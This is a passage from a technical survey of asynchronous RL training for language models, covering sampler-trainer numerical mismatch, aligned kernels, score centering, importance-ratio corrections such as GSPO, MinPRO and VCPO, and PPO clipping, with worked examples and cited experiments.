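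Khatri, Madaan and colleagues compared PipelineRL with the older approach in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In the older approach, the sampler writes a large batch and the trainer makes several updates from it. In PipelineRL, sampling continues throughout, and the trainer pauses if it gets too many updates ahead. To separate final quality from speed, they fitted the results of each run to a curve,

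R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The two approaches had similar ceilings, but PipelineRL approached its ceiling with considerably less compute. A maximum lag of 8 worked best among the values tested. At these moderate lags, the way a system handles old data affected the compute needed to reach a result more than it affected the best result the system could reach.

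### Why two programs disagree about the same weights

No scheduling change removes numerical mismatch, much of which comes from the order of additions. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format widely used for language models. The next number after 2 that BF16 can represent is 2.015625. Adding 0.0078125 to 2 gives a value exactly halfway between them, which rounds back to 2, and adding 0.0078125 again does the same. If the computer adds the two small numbers together first, it gets 0.015625, and adding that to 2 gives 2.015625.

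A language model performs billions of such additions per token, and the sampler and the trainer order them differently. The sampler generates one token at a time for many responses at once, while the trainer processes whole responses in parallel. The same operation therefore runs on arrays of different shapes, and the *kernel* (the small program that carries out an operation on the processor) may group its sums differently for each shape. The sampler's own results can also vary between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that a model can give different answers to the same question at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token. Splitting a calculation across several GPUs can also change the order, and the sampler often uses more GPUs per copy of the model than the trainer does.

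A sampler may also differ from the trainer because it stores numbers at lower precision to save time. It may change the probabilities before choosing a token, as *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes. For example, if it removes the least likely 5% of the distribution and rescales the rest, a token with a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.526. Unless the trainer applies the same rule, its probabilities will differ from the sampler's on nearly every token. Unnoticed bugs in either program may also cause differences.

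*Mixture-of-experts* models add a larger source of disagreement. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. If two experts have almost the same router score, a rounding error can change which one the router selects. Different weights then process the token, which produces a much larger error than the rounding alone. When Ma, Zhang and colleagues compared a sampler and a trainer in 2025, about 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

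### Finer numbers and recorded routes

An easy way to reduce rounding errors is to switch from BF16 to FP16. Both formats have 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of them for precision, so its steps are eight times smaller. In the example above, both orders of addition give 2.015625 in FP16. But FP16 has a much narrower range. It can't represent finite numbers above 65,504, and very small gradients can round to zero, so the trainer has to multiply the loss by a large factor and later divide the gradients by the same factor.

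Qi, Liu and colleagues proposed this switch in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025). They built a set of maths problems that the starting model could already solve some of the time, so a sound algorithm should learn nearly all of them. Several methods that corrected for the mismatch in BF16 collapsed or stayed well below full training accuracy, while simple methods in FP16 came close to it. Marek and Ryabinin agree that FP16 greatly reduces the mismatch but note that some remains.

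The sampler and the trainer both need the higher precision. Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer in 32-bit precision in both programs, and the estimated ceiling of the run rose from 0.52 to 0.61. *Defeating the trainer-generator* examines a system with a BF16 sampler and a 32-bit trainer. The difference in precision kept training from converging.

For a mixture of experts, the usual remedy is *routing replay*. The sampler records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. In R3, the version Ma and colleagues introduced, the trainer still calculates how much weight to give each selected expert, so the router continues to learn. The system has to carry the recorded routes from stage to stage. In verl's *Adding DeepSeek V4 support* (2026), they go from sampling through the log-probability calculation to the updates. This adds a modest amount of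 data. A model with 48 layers and 8 active experts per layer needs 384 expert indices for each token.

Routing replay doesn't make the remaining arithmetic identical. It can also change token probabilities on stale data, because after several updates the current router might choose different experts. Replay makes the trainer evaluate the token with the old experts, so the resulting probability isn't exactly what the current model would give with its own choice.

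### Making the arithmetic identical

The most thorough fix is to make the sampler and the trainer produce bit-for-bit identical probabilities. Zhang, Chai and colleagues describe doing this on 64 of Google's TPU chips without merging the two programs. They wrote kernels that add numbers in a fixed order, however many tokens are in the batch. When several chips each hold part of a sum, every chip adds the parts in the same order. The sampler and the trainer use the same code to turn the model's outputs into a token's probability, and the trainer runs the sampler's calculation with separate rules for computing gradients.

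Comparing three probabilities for each token helps locate errors. The sampler calculates the probability once while generating the text and again while reading the finished text in one pass, and the trainer calculates it a third time. If the sampler's two results differ, the error is in the sampler. If they agree but the trainer's result differs, the error is a mismatch between the sampler and the trainer.

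Exact agreement used to be too slow to be practical. In November 2025, *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, from the widely used open-source sampler vLLM, reported that training with identical arithmetic was 2.4 times slower than ordinary training. Much of the slowdown came from missing optimisations. By May 2026, PyTorch had cut one stage of sampling from 262 seconds to 5.4 and training from 157 seconds to 17.1 in a system that supports exact agreement (*torch.compile for TorchTitan RL*, 2026). vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) followed in August with a much larger model. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures, including those from a test that vLLM published in October.

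| Date | Model | Source | Cost of aligned arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Qwen3 1.7B | vLLM | training 2.4 times slower |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | vLLM | 25% overhead |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Shen and colleagues | 8.7% lower sampling throughput |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Shen and colleagues | sampling step within 10% of the fast version |

The rows cover different measurements on different models, so they don't form a precise trend, but the fall from 2.4 times slower to around 10% slower is too large to come only from differences in definition. An 8.7% drop in sampling throughput makes sampling take about 9.5% longer. If sampling takes 70% of a synchronous step, the whole step becomes about 7% longer. That slowdown is worthwhile if it prevents the run from collapsing, but not if the run would have been stable anyway.

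### REINFORCE Zero: remove the mismatch and reweight the rest

In an asynchronous system, identical arithmetic removes the numerical mismatch but not the staleness. NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact developed REINFORCE Zero (November 2026) to deal with staleness as simply as possible. The method first aligns the kernels, so the mismatch term in the log-ratio is zero. It then multiplies each token's update by its importance ratio, π(yₜ)/μ(yₜ). Unlike most methods, it neither caps this ratio nor rejects samples in which it is extreme.

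Shen and colleagues, who include some of its developers, argue that this works because the two parts of the gap behave differently. The part due to staleness changes smoothly as the weights change, and unclipped importance ratios can control it. The part due to the kernels fluctuates and persists despite the reweighting. In theory an importance ratio corrects for any difference in probability, so the argument for alignment has to depend on noise. If rounding errors occasionally make the ratio of a rare token enormous, that token can dominate an update. Without such errors, the developer may no longer need to cap the ratios.

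REINFORCE Zero trained stably for 20,000 updates. The experiments used lags of 2 and 8 for mathematical reasoning and 64 for tool-using agents, and the model still learned at a lag of 64. Training steps ran at 2.40 times the rate of synchronous training with aligned kernels. Stale data can make each update less useful, but asynchronous training would still finish first if it needed fewer than 2.4 times as many updates to reach the same accuracy.

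### Score centering: keep the mismatch and cancel its drift

Marek and Ryabinin, by contrast, consider it impractical to eliminate the mismatch because doing so would slow sampling too much. They propose instead to cancel the harm it does, specifically the drift described earlier, which is the part of the update that pulls the trainer towards the sampler regardless of which responses succeeded.

Take one position in a response. Let s_v = ∇log π(v) be the score of each possible token v, and let

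s̄ = Σ μ(v) s_v

be the average score over tokens from the sampler. Drift is the average reward multiplied by s̄, so *score centering* subtracts s̄ from the score of the token that the sampler chose, y:

centred score = s_y − s̄.

The average of the centred score over tokens from the sampler is s̄ − s̄ = 0. Subtracting the same quantity from every token's score doesn't change the covariance between reward and score, so

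average of (reward × centred score) = average reward × 0 + covariance of reward and score.

Only the useful signal remains. When the sampler and the trainer agree, s̄ is already zero and the correction does nothing.

The effect is easy to see with the simple policy of the three-answer example, where the score of the chosen token is 1 − π for its own number and −π for the others. The average score s̄ is μ − π, so centring simply replaces π with μ. If every token earns a reward of 1, the average updates are:

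| Token | Trainer's probability | Sampler's probability | Average update, uncorrected | Average update, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 | 0 |

If only A earns the reward, the average update to A's number is 0.20 without correction and 0.24 with centring, compared with 0.25 in on-policy training.

An importance ratio would also remove the drift, but it is noisier. Suppose the trainer gives a rare token a probability of 0.01 and the sampler gives it 0.0001. When the sampler picks that token, reweighting multiplies its update by 100. Centring changes the update to the token's logit by only about 0.01, whichever token the sampler picks.

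Exact centring requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For a batch of 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each, storing them would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin therefore record only the 128 most likely tokens at each position. For the remaining tokens, they use the trainer's probabilities, multiplied by a factor ρ that makes the total equal one. The scores average to zero under π, so the unrecorded tokens drop out of the formula:

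s̄ ≈ Σ (μ(v) − ρπ(v)) s_v, summed over the recorded tokens only.

This worked as well as exact centring in all their tests, even with 32 tokens, and added less than 1% to the running time with their own sampler.

Their first experiments trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the number puzzle Countdown and added fixed random noise to the sampler's weights. Training with capped importance ratios was stable at the lowest noise level, but it collapsed at around step 180 with more noise and at around step 40 with the most. At the highest noise level, only the runs that used score centering, alone or combined with importance ratios, avoided collapse.

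Marek and Ryabinin instead lowered the sampler's precision for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When they also reduced the key-value cache to 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and capped ratios 51%. At the harshest setting, an 8-bit integer sampler with a 4-bit integer cache, score centering reached 30%, capped ratios 12%, and every other method less than 5%. Score centering's advantage is therefore large only when the mismatch is severe. They chose such settings because they think drift builds up over time, so a few hundred steps with a severe mismatch can stand in for a long run with a mild one.

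Score centering does not fully correct for stale data, because it still weights each token by how often the sampler chose it instead of by the current policy's probability. In the three-answer example with a fixed dataset, it gives the same average update as subtracting the mean reward. With A at 2% of the data and B at 93%, it would therefore still favour B, although A is the best answer. In an experiment that refreshed the sampler only every 64 steps, score centering worked best with capped or masked importance ratios. Marek and Ryabinin recommend this combination whenever the trainer can move far from the sampler. The combined method reweights each score by w and then subtracts the average of the reweighted scores.

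Other work supports the correction but suggests that it may not be enough by itself. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, which also treats the gap between trainer and sampler as permanent, starts instead from an objective with a KL penalty and arrives at a score centred on the sampler. *Regularized Score Centering* adds a KL penalty to score centering for asynchronous training on software tasks. In the setup with the larger mismatch, the penalty raised the evaluation score by about 127% over plain score centering and by 51% over score centering with capped ratios. In the other setup, the penalty helped only slightly without the ratios and made the result worse with them.

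### What would decide between the two

The two approaches are close in theory because both avoid the drift that caps and masks cause. If the importance ratio has no cap, the average reweighted score is Σ μ(v) · (π(v)/μ(v)) · s_v = Σ π(v) s_v = 0, so there is no drift for score centering to remove. REINFORCE Zero aligns the kernels so that it can do without caps and masks, while score centering lets a developer keep them and removes the resulting drift.

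The disagreement is therefore practical, about how much overhead alignment adds and whether unclipped ratios remain manageable over long runs. The evidence on overhead favours alignment more than it did when Marek and Ryabinin wrote in September 2026, because the 8.7% figure appeared a month later. But aligned kernels need work for each model and type of hardware, although Shen and colleagues now have an AI agent do this for new models. Alignment also rules out a sampler that runs at lower precision than the trainer, which some developers want for its speed. For those developers, alignment should be compared with the fastest sampler that score centering can keep stable, and its overhead may then be considerably more than 8.7%.

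The existing experiments on stability tested different conditions. The 30-billion-parameter comparison of score centering ran for 800 steps with deliberately poor samplers, while REINFORCE Zero ran for 20,000 updates with perfect numerical agreement. The lags also differed, since REINFORCE Zero trained at a lag of 64, whereas the lag in the score-centering test rose from zero to 63 after each refresh.

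A decisive experiment would train the same model, on the same tasks and hardware, with and without aligned kernels. Each version would run once with unclipped ratios and once with capped ratios plus score centering, at several lags and for many thousands of updates. The experiment would measure accuracy on new problems per GPU-hour, which reflects both the extra compute that alignment requires and any harm from noisy updates. If score centering kept an unaligned system stable for 20,000 updates at the same accuracy, few developers would need identical arithmetic. If it only delayed the collapse, faster sampling would not justify leaving the kernels unaligned.

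## Reweighting old samples by importance ratios

The training objective has to handle any staleness that remains after these measures. The standard correction multiplies each old sample's update by its importance ratio, so a response counts for more if it has become more likely since it was sampled, and for less if it has become less likely. In theory this recovers the on-policy gradient exactly. For long responses the exact correction is usually too noisy to use, so most practical algorithms use a less noisy version that has some bias.

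### The exact correction

On-policy training averages r(y) ∇log π(y) over responses from π. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(y) turns this into an average over responses from μ:

∇J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ μ(y) · w(y) · r(y) ∇log π(y), where w(y) = π(y)/μ(y).

An estimate from old responses is therefore *unbiased*, meaning it equals the true gradient on average, as long as μ gives some probability to every response π could produce. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is w = ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T, where ρₜ = π(yₜ)/μ(yₜ) is the ratio for token t. The same formula works for agents that use tools because, as Li notes, the probabilities of the tool's replies are the same under both policies and cancel.

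In the three-answer example, suppose training has moved the policy to 20% for A, 79% for B and 1% for C, while the data contains them at 5%, 90% and 5%. The weights are 4, 0.88 and 0.2. Without these weights, the average update to A's number is −0.068, which makes the best answer less likely. Weighting changes the average to +0.065, the same as with fresh samples. The weighted scores also average to zero, so subtracting a baseline once again only reduces noise.

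The weight w depends on π, so automatic differentiation may include its gradient by mistake. If the loss contains w · log π, this adds the term log π · ∇w, which Li shows is not part of the policy gradient. The code has to treat w as a constant.

*Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems* (Tong, Li and Sheng, 2026) shows that the estimate remains unbiased even if the model is updated in the middle of a response, as long as each token's ratio uses the version of the model that generated that token. The importance weights of such responses may even vary less than those of responses generated entirely by the oldest version, because the later tokens come from newer policies.

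### Why the noise grows with length

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many batches, but any one batch can be far off. To see how far, suppose that the token log-ratios are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Their mean must be −σ²/2, because ratios average 1 over tokens from μ. The logarithm of a response's weight then has mean −Tσ²/2 and variance Tσ², which gives

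average of w = 1 and average of w² = exp(Tσ²).

In a large batch, the effective sample size as a fraction of the batch is the square of the mean importance ratio divided by the mean of the squared ratios, which equals exp(−Tσ²).

| Spread of token log-ratios (σ) | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 67% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 67% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 8% | 0.005% | practically 0 |

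With σ = 0.05 and 4,000 tokens, about 22,000 old responses carry as much information as one fresh response. The median weight is 0.007, and half of the total weight comes from the responses with the largest weights, about one in 1,300. Two out of three batches of 512 contain none of these responses, so their updates are much too small, while in the remaining batches these responses dominate.

Real log-ratios don't follow this model closely. Most are near zero and a few are large, which makes the weights more uneven than a normal distribution would. Log-ratios in the same response also tend to rise or fall together when training makes the whole response more or less likely, and the variance of the log-weight then grows faster than linearly in T. In a series of posts following up *When Speed Kills Stability*, Li and Liu (2025) give a more general bound. They show that the variance of the weight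 grows at most like (1 + χ²)^T, where χ² is the largest chi-square divergence at any single token. For normal log-ratios, 1 + χ² equals exp(σ²), so this bound agrees with the earlier result.

Because T and σ² are multiplied together, halving the spread of the log-ratios, σ, helps as much as cutting the responses to a quarter of their length. This is one reason to shrink the gap between the two policies before correcting for it.

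### One ratio per token

GRPO and most related algorithms multiply each token's update by that token's own ratio:

Σ ρₜ · A · ∇log π(yₜ), summed over the tokens of a response with advantage A.

This method doesn't multiply the ratios together, so the noise doesn't explode with length. But the gradient is exact only for a hypothetical case in which the current policy chooses one token and the old policy generates everything before and after it. The method doesn't correct for the mismatch between the two policies in the earlier text or in the ending that determined the reward.

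Suppose a maths problem has two methods, X and Y, and the old and current policies both choose each method half the time. The old policy succeeded 20% of the time with X and 60% with Y. Training on other problems has since raised success with X to 90% and left Y unchanged, so X is now the better choice. The on-policy update to X's logit is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.75) = +0.075. But the ratio for the token that chooses X is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the token-weighted update still uses the old success rates. That update is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4) = −0.10, which makes X less likely even though it is the better method. The full-response weight would avoid this because it weights each successful use of X by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

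The policies in this example are far apart. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, argue that token ratios are justified when the policies are close. They write each ratio as 1 + δₜ, so that the full weight is

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)…(1 + δ_T) = 1 + Σ δₜ + terms with products such as δ₁δ₂.

If the deviations are tiny, their products are negligible, leaving 1 + Σ δₜ, which has the same gradient as the sum of the token ratios. The token objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the true one, and a small step that improves it should also improve the expected reward.

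The longer the response, the smaller the deviations must be for the approximation to hold. With 1,000 tokens and every δ equal to 0.0001, the full weight is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. With every δ equal to 0.001, the full weight is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2. Checking individual ratios would not reveal this error, since 1.001 seems close enough to 1.

Li and Liu show that the bias of the token-weighted gradient grows at most like T²Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between the policies at any one token. The bound is quadratic in T because each token's update should be weighted by the product of all T ratios but is weighted only by its own, so each of the T updates lacks T − 1 factors. This is the worst case, since deviations in opposite directions partly cancel. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives bounds on the error of the objective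 that grow only like T^1.5 and T, based on the largest KL divergence at any token.

The two groups draw different conclusions. Li and Liu consider the bias tolerable when it comes only from recent weight updates that the algorithm keeps small, but not when the mismatch is large and has several sources, such as different arithmetic and different experts. The Qwen experiments tested almost exactly this case. Zheng, Lin and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts on 4,096 maths problems, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens. To make the mismatch severe, they ran the sampler in 8-bit precision and the trainer in BF16. With one update per batch, token ratios capped at 5 gave the most stable training and the best scores. Without the ratios, the run soon collapsed. Routing replay reduced the mismatch, but it didn't prevent the collapse without ratios or improve the run with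 them.

So a large worst-case bias doesn't rule out good training. The experiment is weaker evidence for the first-order argument, because leaving out the ratios also allows the drift that Marek and Ryabinin describe, and that drift could explain the collapse.

When the trainer made two or four updates from each batch, runs that used the ratios collapsed early unless they also had both clipping and routing replay. This fits the argument, since each extra update increases the deviations, and a change of experts increases them further. The stable off-policy runs eventually reached about the same peak performance as the on-policy ones.

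### Separating the correction from the limit on each update

PPO and GRPO also use a ratio for clipping, typically to stop a token's probability from moving more than 20% from its starting value. This permitted range is called the *trust region*, and in ordinary PPO its centre is the policy that generated the data.

Ordinary PPO clips the ratio of the current policy to the sampler, which is a poor choice when the data is stale. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.20, the policy at the start of the current batch gives it 0.40, and the latest update raised it to 0.42. The ratio to the sampler is 2.1, so PPO blocks any further increase, even though this batch has hardly changed the probability.

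Jacob Hilton and colleagues proposed *decoupled PPO* in 2021 to solve this. It splits the ratio in two:

π/μ = (π_prox/μ) × (π/π_prox).

The *proximal policy*, π_prox, is the centre of the trust region and is usually the model as it was when the trainer started the batch. The first factor corrects for old data and the second controls clipping. In the example they are 2 and 1.05, so the update isn't clipped and has a total weight of 2.1. This version kept its accuracy at a lag of 4 in the AReaL experiments, while ordinary PPO lost almost half of its accuracy. It still has the bias of token ratios, and it needs an extra pass to compute π_prox.

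Li warns of a common, similar-looking error in which some systems compute π_old in the trainer and treat it as the sampling policy. The ratio then starts at 1 no matter how different the sampler was, so nothing corrects for the numerical mismatch.

### Capping the weights

*Truncated importance sampling* replaces each weight w with min(w, C), where C is a fixed cap. Li gives typical caps of 1.5 to 5 for single tokens and 2 to 10 for whole responses. *IMPALA* caps its ratios in the same way. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed an importance-sampling correction for the mismatch between sampler and trainer in language models.

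The cap introduces bias because no response can count for more than C times its share of the old data, since μ · min(π/μ, C) = min(π, Cμ). In the three-answer example with a fixed dataset, raw rewards and a cap of 2, answer A counts for at most 10%. Training then settles at a probability of 16.7% for A, compared with 8.5% without correction and 100% with uncapped weights. A cap of 8 gives 67%, and A reaches 100% only with a cap of 12 or more. A cap therefore limits how far a policy can improve by training on old data, although in a live system the sampler is soon updated to the newer policy.

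With whole-response weights, the bias also grows with response length. Under the normal model with σ = 0.05, a cap of 8 reduces the average weight from 1 to 0.84 for 1,000-token responses and to 0.28 for 4,000-token ones. The longer responses therefore contribute much less to learning, regardless of their quality.

CISPO, which the company MiniMax introduced in 2025, caps each token's ratio and treats the result as a constant multiplier of ∇log π(yₜ). Every token therefore keeps some influence, including the rare ones that GRPO's clipping would drop. But CISPO does not stop the policy from moving further in the same direction. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) compared methods on an 8-billion-parameter model in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, and CISPO's reward eventually collapsed with both fresh and stale data.

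### A length-normalised ratio for the whole response

Five months before their paper on the first-order argument, members of the same Qwen team had rejected token ratios. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that an importance weight works by averaging over many samples, while GRPO has only one sample at each position in a response. They also argue that the correction should apply to whole responses because the reward does. Their method, GSPO, gives every token in a response the same weight:

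s(y) = (π(y)/π_old(y))^(1/T).

The geometric mean of the token ratios puts long and short responses on the same scale, but it also removes nearly all of the correction. A 5,000-token response that is 148 times as likely under the current policy as under the older one gets a weight of 1.001.

The argument about single samples isn't convincing. The exact correction also uses one sample per response, and it's unbiased because it averages across responses. GSPO still did well in practice. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, with four updates per batch, it learned faster than GRPO and didn't need routing replay. About 10% of the experts that processed a given response changed after each update, which made token ratios volatile, while the probability of the whole response was steadier.

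The benefit probably comes from clipping. GSPO's clipping limits were only 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, so most weights that aren't clipped are too close to 1 to correct much. When Yao, Chen and colleagues removed the weights from GSPO but kept the clipping, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model had learning curves that mostly overlapped with those from full GSPO.

### The prefix ratio and its minimum

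Lei and colleagues look for a correction between weighting by a single token's ratio and weighting by the whole response's ratio. They prove that the exact weight for token t is the product of the ratios up to that point, ρ₁ρ₂…ρₜ, which they call the *prefix ratio*. The ratios of later tokens can be left out if the advantage measures how well the current policy would do from there on. In practice nobody knows that advantage, so the algorithm uses the reward of the old response, whose ending came from the old policy. In the example with methods X and Y, the prefix ratio for the choice of method is still 1, so the update still has the wrong sign.

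The prefix ratio is also a long product, with the noise that this brings. MinPRO, the method that Lei and colleagues propose, replaces the product of the earlier ratios with the smallest of them:

weight of token t = min(ρ₁, …, ρₜ₋₁) × ρₜ, capped at 5 in their experiments.

A very small ratio marks a place where the current policy would probably have written something else. MinPRO then reduces the influence of everything that follows. Here are the weights for a five-token response with one such break:

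| Token | Token ratio | Prefix ratio | MinPRO | GSPO | Full response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.31 |

After the break, MinPRO stays close to the prefix ratio, while the token ratios return to about 1. Over thousands of tokens, MinPRO follows the prefix ratio less closely. The smallest ratio can't rise as the response continues, so it doesn't reflect a prefix becoming more likely again. Exact prefix ratios average 1 at every position, but in one 8-billion-parameter run, MinPRO's weights averaged 0.25 in the first tenth of a response and 0.20 in the last.

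Lei and colleagues tested M2PO, the masking method built on the second moment, on maths with deliberately old data. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks, by the number of updates between sampling and training.

| Method | 0–15 updates | 32–47 updates | 64–79 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8% | 46.4% | 47.0% |
| GSPO | 59.2% | 50.0% | 48.2% |
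| CISPO | 58.7% | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| M2PO | 58.5% | 58.7% | 56.9% |
| MinPRO | 59.3% | 59.4% | 58.3% |

The choice of method hardly matters with fresh data, but GRPO and GSPO lose about ten points when the data is old. MinPRO still scored 57.2% at a lag of more than 256 updates. Its lead over M2PO is less certain, because Lei and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint by its score on these same benchmarks and reported no error bars.

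The full prefix product scored 52.7% at the longest lag in the table, against 58.3% for the minimum. The full product is the weight recommended in theory and the minimum is a biased replacement for it, so this result suggests that noise did more damage than bias.

The largest test used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. Training ran for 120 steps, each with 16 updates, on data 32 to 47 updates old. MinPRO had higher and steadier training rewards than the other four methods, and better average accuracy on the seven benchmarks. Lei and colleagues report this comparison as curves without final scores, so it is better evidence for the ranking than for the size of MinPRO's lead.

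### Taking smaller steps when the weights are uneven

Huang and colleagues keep the whole-response weight, capped at 8, and adjust the rest of the algorithm to account for its noise. In their *Stable Asynchrony* experiments, the effective sample size fell before training collapsed. They argue that a few heavily weighted responses dominate the update and push the policy in a nearly random direction, which makes the next batch of weights even more uneven.

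Their method, *variance controlled policy optimization* (VCPO), makes two changes. The first scales the learning rate:

learning rate = normal rate × √(effective share of this batch / effective share in on-policy training).

If the share falls from 100% to 25%, the step is half as long. The square root comes from a rule of thumb for choosing learning rates at different batch sizes. VCPO calculates the share from the uncapped weights, because capping them first would inflate it.

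The second change is a baseline that minimises the noise of the weighted update. If response i has weight wᵢ, reward Rᵢ and a score of length ‖gᵢ‖, the best baseline is

b = Σ wᵢ²‖gᵢ‖²Rᵢ / Σ wᵢ²‖gᵢ‖².

Responses with large weights and large gradients cause most of the noise, so the formula moves the baseline towards their rewards. For example, suppose two responses have equally large gradients, but one has a reward of 1 and a weight of 3, and the other has a reward of 0 and a weight of 1. Using the mean reward of 0.5 as the baseline multiplies their gradients by 1.5 and −0.5. The formula's baseline of 0.9 multiplies them by 0.3 and −0.9 instead, which reduces the sum of the squared multipliers from 2.5 to 0.9. Computing this baseline during the same backward pass made a training step take 19% longer.

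Huang and colleagues compared VCPO with synchronous training on a number puzzle, on competition maths and on maths with a Python-style tool loop of up to five calls, using a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Task | Lag | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
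| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

In a harsher test, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths at a lag of 12, on GPUs known for a large numerical mismatch. VCPO remained stable, while capped weights, GSPO, FP16, several masking rules and a small KL penalty failed to prevent collapse. Among the caps and masks, training stayed stable longest with a cap of 8 on the whole-response weight.

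Each of VCPO's two changes improved stability by itself. Reducing the noise in the weights made collapse less likely, which is better evidence that noisy weights cause collapse than the order of events alone. The evidence isn't conclusive, because smaller steps also slow the growth of staleness and may reduce numerical mismatch, as Zhang and colleagues found. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth also made training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and reached a lower accuracy than with VCPO. The experiments covered only dense models, and the maths responses in the table's first two rows had at most 2,048 tokens. Whole-response weights would be much harder to control at 32,000 tokens.

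### When reweighting is enough

Reweighting needs an accurate record of the sampler's probabilities, which human-written text lacks. It also needs data that covers what the current policy would write.

Whole-response weights are enough when responses are short or the gap between the old and current policies is very small. Under the normal model, Tσ² must stay below about 0.69 to keep the effective sample size above half the batch. That allows a σ of 0.026 at 1,000 tokens but only 0.007 at 16,000. Developers can log the effective sample size to check this without relying on the normal model. If it drops only occasionally, VCPO can handle those batches by taking smaller steps.

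Token ratios are the practical choice for long responses, and they are enough when the total deviation over a response is small. In the Qwen runs with one update per batch, the deviation was small enough for stable training despite an 8-bit sampler. REINFORCE Zero used uncapped token ratios at lags of up to 64, but only after removing the numerical mismatch. The Qwen runs without clipping collapsed when they had both a large mismatch and several updates per batch. Zhang and colleagues add that importance sampling may fail in extended runs, so a few hundred stable steps don't show that the correction will keep working.

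## Clipping and masking the samples that have drifted too far

*Clipping* and *masking* remove a token, or a whole response, from the update once its probability has moved too far, whereas reweighting keeps every sample and changes how much it counts. Removing these samples limits the damage from extreme ratios, but they aren't chosen at random, so each rule biases the update differently.

### Which tokens PPO's clip removes

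Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to make several updates from one batch without moving the policy too far. For a token with importance ratio ρ and advantage A, PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A).

The clip function leaves ρ alone inside the range and replaces it with the nearest limit outside. When the minimum is the clipped term, the expression no longer depends on the weights, so the token's gradient is zero. Otherwise the gradient is ρA ∇log π. With the common choice of ε = 0.2, the cases are:

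| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | gradient kept | gradient kept | no gradient |
| Negative | no gradient | gradient kept | gradient kept |

Suppose a token was sampled with probability 0.20 and has an advantage of 1. If its probability is now 0.26, the ratio is 1.3, and PPO takes the minimum of 1.3 and the clipped value, 1.2. Because 1.2 is a constant, the token contributes no gradient. If its probability has instead fallen to 0.14, the minimum of 0.7 and 0.8 is 0.7, which still depends on the weights, so the update can raise the probability again. With an advantage of −1, the token contributes no gradient at 0.14 but still does at 0.26. PPO therefore drops a token only when its probability has moved past the limit in the direction that increases the objective.

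At the first update on a fresh batch, the current policy is the one that generated the text, so every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. Clipping therefore never limits the first step, and it does nothing in a run that makes one on-policy update per batch. On stale data, only decoupled PPO guarantees that the first step is unclipped. Ordinary PPO compares the current policy with the old sampler, so many ratios may start outside the clipping range.

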